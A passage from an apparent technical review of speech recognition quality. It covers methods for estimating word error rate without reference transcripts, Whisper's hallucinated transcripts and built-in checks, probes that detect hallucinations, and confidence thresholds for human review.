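| Other recogniser, same year | 16.0 | 21.6 | 17.4 | 21.0 |
| Same recogniser, other year | 12.8 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.0 |
| Other recogniser, other year | 14.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 23.0 |

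When both the recogniser and the year changed, the estimator beat the constant guess by only 0.7 points on the best recogniser and 3.2 on the weakest. Yet the mismatch was mild, because the recordings from both years were TED talks. Estimation errors of 15 to 20 points are large for recognisers whose average utterance WER ranged from 15.9% to 30.8%.

Ali and Renals (2018), in *Word Error Rate Estimation for Speech Recognition*, describe e-WER, a program that separately estimates the number of errors in an utterance and the number of words spoken. Dividing the total estimated errors in a programme by the total estimated words weights each utterance by its length. For example, if one utterance has two errors in four words and another has one in sixteen, the average of their WERs is 28%, but the WER of the two combined is 3/20, or 15%.

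e-WER was trained on Arabic television programmes from Al Jazeera and tested on 24 programmes that BBC Monitoring had collected from other broadcasters. The root-mean-square error of its sentence estimates was 16.9 points with likelihoods from inside the recogniser and 35.0 without them. But its estimate for the whole test set was 25.3% with the likelihoods and 30.3% without them, against a true WER of 28.5%, so the version with much worse sentence estimates came closer overall. Estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low, so an accurate total does not mean that the method can find the recordings that failed.

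*Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (Ali and Renals, 2020) describes a later version, e-WER2, that does not use the recogniser being assessed. It uses only the audio and the output of a phone recogniser that other researchers had trained on Hungarian. Its estimates correlated at 0.56 with the true sentence WERs, and it estimated the overall WER at 30.9%. Such a program can learn which audio is difficult, but it must give the same estimate for every recogniser, including one that handles that audio well.

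Later estimators replaced hand-made features with large pretrained networks. *Multilingual Word Error Rate Estimation* (Chowdhury and Ali, 2023) describes e-WER3, which uses one network to convert the audio into vectors and another to convert the recogniser's transcript. A small third network estimates the WER from both.

### The proxy-reference method, step by step

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, added a second recogniser whose transcript stands in for the missing reference. The method has six steps:

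1. The recogniser under test transcribes the audio.
2. A second recogniser, the proxy, transcribes the same audio. The team ranked 41 recognisers by average performance and used the best one other than the recogniser under test.
3. Software counts the edits between the two transcripts and divides by the length of the proxy's transcript, which gives a proxy WER.
4. A model called SONAR converts the audio and the tested transcript into one vector each. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well their content matches.
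5. A regression model, built mainly from decision trees, estimates the number of wrong words from the proxy WER and the cosine.
6. Dividing this number by the length of the reference gives the estimated WER.

Suppose someone says "turn the heating down" and the recogniser outputs "turn the heat in town". If the proxy's transcript is correct, there are three edits over four words, so the proxy WER equals the true WER of 75%. If the proxy outputs "turn the heating town", the error it shares with the recogniser, "town" for "down", is not counted, and the proxy WER is only 50%.

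If "reference length" in the last step means the length of the human transcript, the published rates depend on the transcript that the method is meant to replace. A user without that transcript would have to substitute the length of the proxy's transcript, which could be badly wrong on difficult audio.

Waheed and colleagues trained the regression on standard test collections and applied it to four others. When the recogniser had not been used in training either, the estimated number of wrong words per utterance was off by 1.07 on average. Leaving out the cosine made no real difference (1.05), but leaving out the proxy raised the error to 3.33. With a poor proxy (average WER 51.0%), the error was 2.09, the same as for the team's reconstruction of e-WER3, which uses no proxy.

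The next table gives the true and estimated WERs for four of the 41 recognisers on the unseen collections, with 1,000 utterances sampled from each. For these estimates, the regression was trained on other output from the same recogniser.

| Test speech | Parakeet transducer (NVIDIA) | Whisper large-v3 | MMS, 102 languages (Facebook) | SpeechLLM-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | 3.5% / 6.1% | 4.6% / 5.9% | 24.0% / 24.9% | 15.3% / 16.6% |
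| Mock medical consultations | 14.6% / 13.3% | 18.7% / 12.0% | 70.2% / 67.8% | 42.0% / 41.8% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 27.3% / 37.6% | 64.7% / 73.9% | 93.4% / 99.0% | 121.1% / 125.4% |
| Accented parliamentary speeches | 18.1% / 10.4% | 19.2% / 18.1% | 39.4% / 38.2% | 157.0% / 59.3% |

The abstract reports single-digit differences in every configuration, but several are larger. The estimates still clearly separate the collections on which a recogniser failed from those on which it worked, with one exception. SpeechLLM's true WER on the parliamentary speeches was 157.0%, but the estimate was 59.3%. Its character error rate was 47.3%, close to the estimate of 49.0%, so some of the WER gap may come from how the recogniser divided its output into words.

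Most of the high error rates in the table come from cases that favour the method, because a much better recogniser was available as the proxy. Parakeet had the lowest WER of the 41 recognisers on air traffic control, so its proxy was necessarily worse. The proxy's errors counted as disagreements, which probably explains why the estimate was ten points too high. If the best available recogniser fails completely, there is no better proxy to reveal the failure.

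### When the true error rate is high

Other tests on unfamiliar speech show more clearly that high error rates are harder to predict. Elloumi, Besacier and colleagues (2018), in *ASR Performance Prediction on Unseen Broadcast Programs Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, deliberately chose difficult French programmes for the test. The WER was 22.3% on the examples that trained the estimators and 31.2% on the test programmes. One estimator was TranscRater, an open-source tool from Jalalvand, Negri and colleagues (2016) that uses hand-made features. The other was a network that learnt its own features from the transcript and the sound wave. Their estimates were:

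| Test speech | True WER | TranscRater | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 21.5% | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Spontaneous | 38.8% | 28.7% | 34.0% |

TranscRater estimated the WER almost exactly on speech with a WER near the training average, but its estimate was ten points too low on the harder speech. Its estimates for single utterances clustered around the training average. The network reproduced the peaks at 0% and 100% in the true distribution, but its average error per utterance was still 19.2 points, against 22.0 for TranscRater.

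Estimates drift towards the average because of the way estimators learn. Training usually minimises the squared error, and when the evidence is weak, the safest guess is close to the mean. If the estimates ŷ of a linear model have a correlation r with the true error rates y, whose mean is μ, a straight-line fit gives

average ŷ for a true rate y = μ + r²(y − μ)

With a mean WER of 22% and a correlation of 0.6 between estimated and true WER, utterances with a true WER of 100% get an average estimate of 22 + 0.36 × 78, or about 50%. A user who discards everything with an estimate above 60% would keep many of these complete failures, even though the test speech resembles the training speech.

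The range of error rates in the training examples also matters. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, controlled it by making the errors themselves. Software deleted words from TED transcripts, replaced others with similar-sounding ones ("thousand" became "gunned") and inserted extra words, until a transcript reached a chosen WER. The team then tested the estimators on the output of five recognisers, including Whisper, and averaged the results:

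| WER of the training examples | Newspaper sentences (true WER 11.1%): typical error | Correlation | Telephone calls (true WER 43.7%): typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–20% | 10.9 points | 0.45 | 32.4 points | 0.63 |
| 42–60% | 19.6 points | 0.39 | 25.9 points | 0.67 |
| 82–100% | 45.9 points | 0.37 | 31.3 points | 0.66 |

The estimates were best when the training range was close to the true WER, which a user does not know for unfamiliar speech. On telephone calls the correlation hardly changed with the range, so the wrong range mostly made the estimates less accurate without changing their ranking much. Training on artificial errors still helped with unfamiliar speech. An estimator trained on them in steps from 10% to 100% had a correlation of 0.67 on telephone calls, while those trained on the output of a single recogniser reached at most 0.56.

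A change of language can make estimates too high or too low. Chowdhury and Ali tested two estimators on Italian recordings with a true WER of 17%. The one trained on Arabic estimated 41% and the one trained on English 10%. A version trained on five languages, including Italian, estimated 14%. They cap the WER at 100% in training, so e-WER3 cannot learn to distinguish a transcript with every word wrong from one with twice as many invented words as spoken ones.

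Even a move from simulated to real recordings can weaken an estimator. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) tested estimators on overlapping speech after software had separated the speakers' voices. The correlation with the true WER fell from 0.75 on artificial mixtures to 0.41 on real ones for an existing estimator, and from 0.78 to 0.55 for the paper's own.

### Scoring the audio against each transcript

READ, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Read What You Hear*, needs no training on recognition errors. It uses a text-to-speech model, which has learnt how likely each short unit of sound is, given a text and the preceding sounds. Instead of generating speech, the model processes the units y₁ to y_T of the actual recording together with a candidate transcript x:

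READ(x, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A lower value means that the transcript fits the audio better. If the speaker said "down" and the transcript has "town", the terms of the sum should rise around that word, so READ can also locate a disagreement between two candidate transcripts.

The READ score is a modern version of P(X | W), the acoustic probability in older recognisers. Both rank candidate transcripts for one recording but do not estimate a WER. Li, Wang and colleagues report a correlation with WER, but they calculated it from the difference between the READ values of the hypothesis and the reference transcript.

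READ is still useful for ranking transcripts. On telephone conversations, choosing among Whisper's five best hypotheses by READ lowered the WER from 15.0% to 11.9%, and a perfect choice would have given 10.5%. The team also combined four recognisers, using the output with the lowest READ wherever they disagreed. On clean audiobooks mixed with noise at 0 dB, the combination had a WER of 4.9%, against 6.8% for the best single recogniser. On conversations that mixed Mandarin and English, also at 0 dB, the WER fell from 41.6% to 30.0%. READ can find the best of several bad transcripts, but a user could not learn from it that the error rate was still 30%.

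### Agreement between recognisers

The same experiments included ROVER, an older method that aligns the recognisers' outputs and takes a vote on each word. At 0 dB, voting gave a WER of 11.5% on the audiobooks, much worse than the best single recogniser, since the weaker recognisers could outvote the one that was right.

Agreement can also serve as a confidence measure. Software runs two recognisers on the same audio and trusts the transcript if their outputs match. If d(A, B) is the number of edits between transcripts A and B, and R is the unknown reference, then

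d(A, B) ≤ d(A, R) + d(B, R)

Two transcripts of the same recording that differ by ten edits contain at least ten errors in total, but the difference does not show which has more. A small difference does not guarantee few errors, because two identical transcripts can contain any number of them.

Agreement between two recognisers is weaker evidence that a word is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each recogniser gets 50 of 100 words wrong. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and when both get a word wrong, they choose the same wrong word a fifth of the time. In the second column, they have similar weaknesses because they were trained on similar data.

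| Words | Different training data | Similar training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 25 | 40 |
| Both wrong, with the same word | 5 | 30 |
| Total agreement | 30 | 70 |
| Share of agreed words that are wrong | 17% | 43% |

The recognisers are equally inaccurate in both columns, but they agree on more than twice as many words in the second. A user would take the higher agreement as a sign of a better transcript.

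Developers often use agreement between recognisers to select machine-made transcripts for training, and some try to choose recognisers that make independent errors. *PersianVox* (2026) compares a CTC recogniser, which tends to delete words, with a transducer, which is more prone to substitutions and insertions. The filter kept 2,409 of 3,843 hours of speech. *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (2025) averages the character error rates between three recognisers of different designs. *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026) takes a majority vote among three Thai versions of the large Whisper model, and people then check the transcripts. Shared errors are more likely here because the three models have a common origin.

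Comparing related recognisers can still help to filter out unreliable transcripts. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) compares the original Whisper with a version fine-tuned on children's speech. In one set of dialogues, a language model accepted 79.4% of the fine-tuned version's transcripts as reliable, and these had a WER of 11.1%. Also requiring both versions to produce identical text left 40.5% of the utterances, with a WER of 2.6%. The original had a WER of 52.6% on these dialogues and the fine-tuned version 24.7%, so fine-tuning had evidently removed many errors that the two would otherwise have shared.

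Even a comparison of many recognisers misses some of the errors they share. *ASR in German* (2022) collects the utterances that every tested model got wrong, which were expected to result from shared training data or poor test recordings. Two recognisers that output nothing for a noisy recording also agree perfectly, even though each has a WER of 100%.

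## Fluent transcripts of speech that never occurred, 2022 to 2026

In speech recognition, a hallucination is fluent transcript text with no basis in the audio. For example, Whisper transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." When Radford and colleagues released Whisper in 2022, their list of its failures included repeated phrases, missing words at the start or end of a segment, and "complete hallucination", meaning a transcript unrelated to the recording. Hallucinations are hard to catch because most confidence measures rely on signs that the recogniser was undecided, and it may show none when it hallucinates.

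### How a recogniser learns to invent text

Much of the problem comes from Whisper's training data, which consists of 30-second segments of internet audio paired with text. Radford and colleagues used filters to remove transcripts that other recognisers had probably produced. They then inspected the sources with high error rates by hand and still found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it. Training on such pairs teaches the network to output text that nobody said in the segment.

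Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names. Many online transcripts include the speaker's name, which can rarely be inferred from 30 seconds of audio, so the models learnt to output plausible names that were almost always wrong. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without names stopped this. Other mismatches between audio and transcript are harder to find. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that segments of silence, noise or music may be paired with arbitrary text. Atwany and colleagues cite earlier work that traced phrases such as "Thank you for watching" to YouTube videos.

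The same training can lead a recogniser to give invented text a high confidence score. Suppose 80% of the training segments containing only closing music had the caption "Thank you for watching". Training would push the probability of that caption towards 0.8 on similar music. The score would correctly reflect the training data but would not show that the caption was invented.

Fluency raises the scores further, because each token makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose a recogniser invents a ten-token sentence, giving the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.95. The average log-probability is (ln 0.05 + 9 ln 0.95)/10 = −0.35, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.71 per token. The doubtful first token is obvious from the minimum probability of 0.05 but not from the average.

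Even when a recogniser gets a word right, it often relies more on context than on sound. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the audio of single words and short phrases with silence and measured how far the probability of the right text fell. They tested six recognisers, including Whisper, on audiobooks, meetings and TED talks. For 33% to 49% of the correctly recognised single words, depending on the recogniser, the probability fell by half or less. When the recognisers transcribed the altered recordings, they still output 69% to 96% of the words and phrases that depended this weakly on the audio. A high softmax score can therefore come largely from context, and the score alone does not show when it does. The method needs a reference transcript, so it can diagnose a recogniser but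 cannot score new recordings.

### Whisper's built-in checks

Whisper's software calculates three values for each segment and compares them with fixed thresholds:

| Value | Sign of trouble | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | below −1 | text the model was unsure of |
| Compression ratio | above 2.4 | repeated text |
| No-speech probability | above 0.6, if the average log-probability is also below −1 | silence and noise |

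An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with gzip, which shortens repetitive text far more than ordinary text. The no-speech probability is the probability that the model gives to its special token for segments without speech. For the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day", an example in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the average log-probability is −0.29 and the compression ratio is 1.24, so the sentence passes easily.

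If the average log-probability or the compression ratio crosses its threshold, Whisper transcribes the segment again. The first attempt uses a temperature of 0, which favours the most probable tokens. Later attempts raise the temperature in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, and draw tokens at random from the flattened distribution. This can break a loop of repeated phrases, but Whisper's makers, quoted by the GDELT Project, acknowledge that the new text is also less likely to be correct. When the project, which monitors news media, switched this fallback off for a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript. In Radford and colleagues' own tests on long recordings, however, adding the fallback to beam search changed none of the seven word error rates. Adding the no-speech check lowered the average rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

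A short, confident invention can pass all three checks. "Thank you." has no repetition for the compression check to detect. The no-speech check rejects a segment only if its average log-probability is also low, because Radford and colleagues found the no-speech token unreliable on its own. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and then invents the ten-token sentence with an average log-probability of −0.35, the software keeps the sentence. Aparin and colleagues add that the no-speech probability is often unexpectedly low on such segments. An option to skip suspicious words surrounded by silence is off by default, according to Mintlify, which publishes documentation for the software.

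Users of newer commercial models may not get these values. OpenAI returns them for its hosted Whisper model in a detailed output format that it does not offer for its newer gpt-4o-transcribe.

### Hallucination rates and distribution shift

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was an early audit of the problem, using recordings from research into aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage. According to Atwany and colleagues' summary, about 1% of Whisper's outputs contained hallucinations, and 40% of those, or roughly one in 250 of all outputs, included violent or otherwise harmful content. Later versions of Whisper may behave differently.

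Atwany and colleagues then measured how hallucinations increase as speech becomes less like clean audiobooks. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, compared each transcript with its reference and decided whether the differences were inventions or ordinary errors. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs with inventions. For Whisper large v3, some of the results were:

| Test speech | WER | Hallucination rate |
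|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court recordings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Home recordings | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |

The court recordings and the medical consultations have nearly the same WER, but the hallucination rate is more than three times as high on the court recordings. The high WER on air traffic control comes partly from formatting, because "23" counts as wrong when the reference has "two three".

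To measure the distance from the audiobooks, the team recorded the recogniser's internal vectors h at each of its L layers, for the audiobooks s and for another collection t. The shift is the average squared distance between their means:

shift = (1/L) Σₗ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²

Both the WER and the hallucination rate rose almost linearly with this shift, with a correlation of 0.91 for hallucinations. The measure needs no transcripts, so someone with access to the network could calculate it for a new archive. But the published formula compares only means, so it would give zero for two collections with the same mean and very different spreads. Each point in the correlation is also a whole collection, so the result helps to predict which archives will have more hallucinations but is little help in finding the transcripts that contain them.

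Recognisers without a text decoder had the lowest hallucination rates relative to their WER. One of them, HuBERT, had a WER of 58.5% on the home recordings, nearly twice Whisper's, but its hallucination rate of 14.3% was slightly lower than Whisper's. This fits the explanation that hallucinations come largely from what the decoder has learned about which words usually follow which.

### Human labels for 3,611 audio segments

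In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people label hallucinations in transcripts of real speech. They ran seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries, and kept the segments on which the outputs disagreed most. Annotators listened to each segment and marked text as hallucinated if it had no phonetic correspondence to the audio. An invented "thank you" would count, but "town" for "down" would be an ordinary error. Two people labelled each output independently, and a third settled disagreements.

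The seven recognisers each hallucinated in between 21.4% and 43.8% of their outputs. The team deliberately chose difficult segments, so these are not everyday rates. Parakeet, a transducer, hallucinated in 33.7% of its outputs, so the problem is not limited to Whisper's design. On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of a recogniser's hallucinations, and thirteen phrases, such as "okay" and "thank you", appeared on all seven recognisers' lists of hallucinated phrases. Agreement between recognisers is therefore a weaker confidence measure, since systems from different developers may invent the same phrase. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

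*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to compare ways of detecting hallucinations by Whisper large v3. Of the model's 3,611 outputs, 858 (23.8%) contained hallucinations. The researchers trained detectors on part of the data and tested them on the remaining 745 segments, which came from other meetings.

They compared the detectors by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged outputs that really contain a hallucination, with recall R, the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags:

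F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | Reference transcript needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in values | no | 23.6% |
| Language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | no | 32.8% |
| Text features | no | 37.7% |
| Probe of decoder states | no | 62.1% |
| Language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | yes | 58.7% |
| Text features | yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and probe combined | yes | 68.3% |

The probe's precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 15% of the test outputs contained a hallucination. Flagging every output would therefore give an F1 of about 26%, slightly higher than that of a classifier trained on Whisper's own checks. The two other methods that use only the output text and basic timing score somewhat above this baseline.

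Without a reference transcript, the most useful text feature was characters per second, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.68. It helps detect loops and other text too long for the recording. Searching for phrases that Whisper is known to invent was little better than guessing, at 0.54, probably because people on earnings calls really do say "thank you" and "okay". The language model had a list of such phrases and ten labelled examples, but it had only the text, in which an invented sentence can look entirely normal.

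The prompt that Atwany and colleagues used to measure hallucination rates also did poorly on these data. Given that prompt and the reference transcripts, GPT-4o mini found 62.6% of the hallucinations, but only 30.1% of the outputs it flagged contained one. Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators defined hallucination by sound, while the prompt also counts large changes of meaning. Even so, the hallucination rates in their 2025 study are rough estimates.

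### What the probe detects

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of an already trained network. Whisper large v3 has 32 decoder layers, and each produces a vector for every token. Jasiński and colleagues used a small recurrent network as the probe. It reads the vectors from two of these layers in token order and estimates whether the output contains a hallucination. On the test segments, the probe had a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%.

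In a simpler experiment that tested one layer at a time, the middle layers best separated hallucinated from clean outputs, with ROC areas up to 0.82. The first six and last five were clearly worse. Whisper's token probabilities come from the last layer, which may be one reason the built-in checks miss cases that the probe detects.

The combined detector uses the probe's score, the recording's length and the text classifier's score, and has an F1 of 68.3%. It cannot monitor new recordings, which have no reference transcript, because the text classifier compares the output with one. It can help developers evaluate recognisers, since it catches about as many hallucinations as the probe with far fewer false alarms.

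Jasiński and colleagues also compared the probe's errors with those of the text classifier and the language model, both of which had the reference transcripts. All three caught 39% of the hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, nearly all of them single function words such as "was" or "The". One extra "the" rarely makes a transcript useless, so these misses matter little to people who want to exclude complete failures. The probe's recall was 59% for single-word hallucinations and rose to 75% on recordings longer than eight seconds.

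The test segments contained far more hallucinations than ordinary recordings do. The probe wrongly flagged about 9% of the hallucination-free outputs. *Careless Whisper* found hallucinations in 1% of outputs. If the probe had the same false alarm rate on recordings like those, only about one in fourteen of the outputs it flagged would contain a hallucination. Ordinary recordings are easier, so the false alarm rate might be lower on them.

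### Signals on audio without speech

The vectors from Whisper's encoder also help predict whether it will treat noise as speech. Aparin and colleagues averaged these vectors over time for about 62,000 recordings of noise and everyday sounds, then trained a linear classifier on each layer to make this prediction. Classifiers on deeper layers did better. The ROC area on 27,000 test recordings, averaged over all layers, was 0.77 for Whisper large v3 and 0.76 for the small version.

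A recording counted as a hallucination if Whisper's no-speech filter would have let it through. By this definition, the rate on the test recordings was 86.9% for large v3 and 72.6% for small. The labels depend on the filter's two inputs, average log-probability and no-speech probability, so the classifier predicts when the filter will fail. No person checked whether the text was invented.

Changing the encoder's vectors also changed the outputs, which suggests that these signals contribute to the failure. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few out of thousands of features. Shifting ten of these features in the last encoder layer lowered the hallucination rate of large v3 from 86.9% to 29.0%. The word error rate on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings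 rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. They suspect that the autoencoder, which had not been trained on Chinese speech, distorted the vectors.

In *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), probes of the decoder separated speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy between layers 10 and 28. The test used 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, with a focus on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. But the speech came from collections of recorded reading and the other sounds from sound libraries, so the two groups were easy to tell apart. The test did not include the harder and more useful task of telling loud noise alone from loud noise with faint speech beneath it.

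### Recognisers built on large language models

Many recent recognisers use a general language model as the decoder. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, the software places these before the text, and the language model generates the transcript. This model was trained on far more text than any speech collection contains and can often follow instructions.

Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe four ways in which such a system can lose touch with the audio:

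| Failure | Example or definition |
|---|---|
| Translation | part of a sentence that mixes Chinese and English comes out in the other language |
| Following instructions | the speaker says "please translate" and the system translates |
| Repetition | a phrase repeats for a long time without any basis in the audio |
| Large deletion | most of the spoken words are missing |

Confidence scores based on how the text reads, or on its tokens, may do little to detect translated phrases or deleted words. A translated phrase may be fluent and correct in meaning, and deleted words have no token scores.

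The team found these failures in Qwen3-ASR, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and GLM-ASR. They built the test sets from outputs that had already failed, so their results do not show how common the failures are. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a study of whispered speech, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often systems invent text from noise. They collected 1,000 recordings of sounds such as wind and humming machines, some with very faint speech, and counted how often each system produced text for files without transcribable speech. The rate was 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3% for Fun-ASR and 35.5% for a version of Qwen2-Audio that they had trained further.

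Xu and colleagues' own system invented text for only 4.5% of the files. It includes a module that learns to predict the pitch of a voice and to fill in hidden parts of the encoder's output. The decoder treats frames where this module makes larger errors as less reliable and gives them less attention. They also included 200 hours of pure noise in the final training, so the pitch module may not account for the whole difference. They built the noise set themselves, and it is hard to compare with Aparin and colleagues' recordings.

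Kuang and colleagues' remedy shows that some of these failures do include a step where the recogniser was uncertain. At each step, their software considers only tokens at least 55% as probable as the top token and picks the one that best matches the audio. With this method, an automatic detector no longer found a hallucination in 53% of 800 failed outputs from Qwen3-ASR. The method can change an output only if at least one step has a close rival to the top token, whose softmax score at that step can then be at most 1/(1 + 0.55), or about 0.65. The minimum token score would therefore have indicated some uncertainty in about half of the failures. However, correct transcripts also contain uncertain tokens, and the other failures provide no such evidence of uncertainty.

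Of the 3,997 repaired transcripts that then passed the detector, across all four systems, 28.8% were accurate, 52.0% contained ordinary errors, and the rest still contained hallucinations when the researchers compared them with the references.

### Probes under new conditions

A probe is trained on one recogniser's behaviour on one collection of labelled speech, so, like a confidence module, it may fail on other speech. Barański and colleagues trained linear probes on the earnings calls and tested them on an older dataset that includes non-speech sounds. A probe on three decoder layers had an F1 of 56.1% on the earnings calls and 77.3% on the older dataset, and the researchers conclude that such detectors can generalise.

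The share of hallucinations also affects F1. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 46% of the older dataset's outputs counted as hallucinations, compared with 15% of the earnings calls. Flagging every output in the older dataset would give an F1 of about 63%, so much of the apparent improvement comes from the data. The probe clearly retained some skill, though, because it classified 80% of those outputs correctly, while calling every output clean would have been right for only 54%.

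Transfer was weaker in Aparin and colleagues' study, even between collections of noise. Probes trained only on the smallest collection (930 recordings) had ROC areas of 0.46 to 0.69 on the others. Training on all the collections together raised the areas to between 0.70 and 0.80, but some of the test sounds then came from the same sources as the training sounds.

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, on two recognisers built on language models, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. They examined attention, the weights with which a network combines earlier audio and text at each step. In one part of Voxtral, attention moves steadily through the recording during a correct transcription but stays near the start during a hallucination. The team therefore measured, among other things,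 how much attention goes to the audio instead of the preceding text, and how much it changes from one token to the next.

They trained a linear classifier on these measurements for 40,000 parliamentary speeches in four languages. The labels were automatic and combined the WER with a score for differences in meaning. Nearly everything that this rule labelled as a hallucination was one in a hand-labelled sample, but it missed more than half of those that people had found. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the classifier and for the average token entropy:

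| Test | Share of hallucinations | Qwen2-Audio: entropy | Qwen2-Audio: attention | Voxtral: entropy | Voxtral: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary speeches | about 3% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Telephone calls | 16–21% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Speech translation | 5% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The attention classifier was better on the parliamentary speech it had trained on. On telephone calls, entropy did better than the classifier for Qwen2-Audio and nearly as well for Voxtral. Waldendorf and colleagues explain that noisy conversation makes the recognisers less certain, which helps entropy. The larger share of hallucinations in the calls also raises the area under the curve for any useful score, so entropy may not have improved as much as the figures suggest.

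The classifier's threshold failed more clearly than its ranking. On the telephone calls, it flagged 79% of Qwen2-Audio's outputs, although only about 21% contained hallucinations. It flagged 27% of Voxtral's outputs, against a true share of 16%. Reducing Voxtral's measurements from 300 to 99 lowered the area on parliamentary speech from 0.68 to 0.66 but raised it on telephone calls from 0.61 to 0.64, so a simpler probe may transfer better. The recognisers' WERs on these calls were only about 20%, so the result may not hold when most words are wrong.

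On speech translation, the classifier did little better than chance until the team trained it on translations, which raised both areas to about 0.44. Of the 50 most useful attention components for each measurement, only 8% to 32% were the same for both tasks. Studies of text-only language models report similar difficulties. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that performance dropped substantially on other datasets and that no method transferred consistently.

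Moving a probe to another recogniser is harder still, because the vectors of two networks have no common meaning and may differ in length. Glazer and colleagues trained separate probes for Whisper and Qwen2-Audio to distinguish perfect transcripts from those with the highest WERs. On audiobooks, the best accuracy was 93.4% for Whisper and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio, although both use the same encoder. The decoder can therefore greatly affect how well a probe works, even when each system has its own probe. Barański and colleagues did transfer a detector between recognisers without loss, with an average ROC area of 0.83 on systems it was not trained on, but most of its seven text measurements require a reference transcript.

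## Rejecting, reviewing and abstaining, 2024 to 2026

A confidence score matters only if it changes what happens to a word. Software can accept the word, send it to a person for review, leave a gap in the transcript or ask the speaker to repeat it. Each choice has drawbacks, and the best threshold depends on how serious they are.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose that reviewing a word costs 1 and letting an error through costs 10. If a word has probability p of being right, accepting it costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9. With a review cost R and an error cost E, software should accept a word if

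p > 1 − R/E

E, the cost of an error, varies from word to word. For a company analysing customer calls, *Amazon Transcribe*, AWS's guide to responsible use of its recogniser, ranks substitutions in product names and account numbers above missing content, and missing content above extra words. If a wrong account number costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold for account numbers rises to 0.99. If a wrong "the" costs less than a review, it is never worth reviewing. A threshold can't catch missing content, because missing words have no score.

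The rule also needs calibrated scores. With the product that gives every word a score of 0.95, whatever the audio, the software predicts 50 errors in 1,000 words. It accepts every word because those errors would cost 500 and review would cost 1,000. That is right if 95% of the words are correct. If half are wrong, the errors cost 5,000, five times as much as reviewing every word. Even a score that ranks the words perfectly leads to the same loss if all the wrong words score above 0.9.

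Statisticians study such decisions as selective classification. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with describing, in 2010, the trade-off between the share of cases a system answers and its error rate on them. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to reject cases by softmax score so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. Such a guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled examples used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds when the two differ greatly.

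### Marking doubtful words for editors

Review usually means that an editor reads the transcript with the low-scoring words marked. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested whether the marks point to real errors and whether they help. They ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings of three minutes each. For each transcript, they used the threshold that gave the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms:

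| Recogniser | WER | Average confidence | Average best threshold | Flagged words that were wrong | Wrong words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 49% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 52% | 56% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
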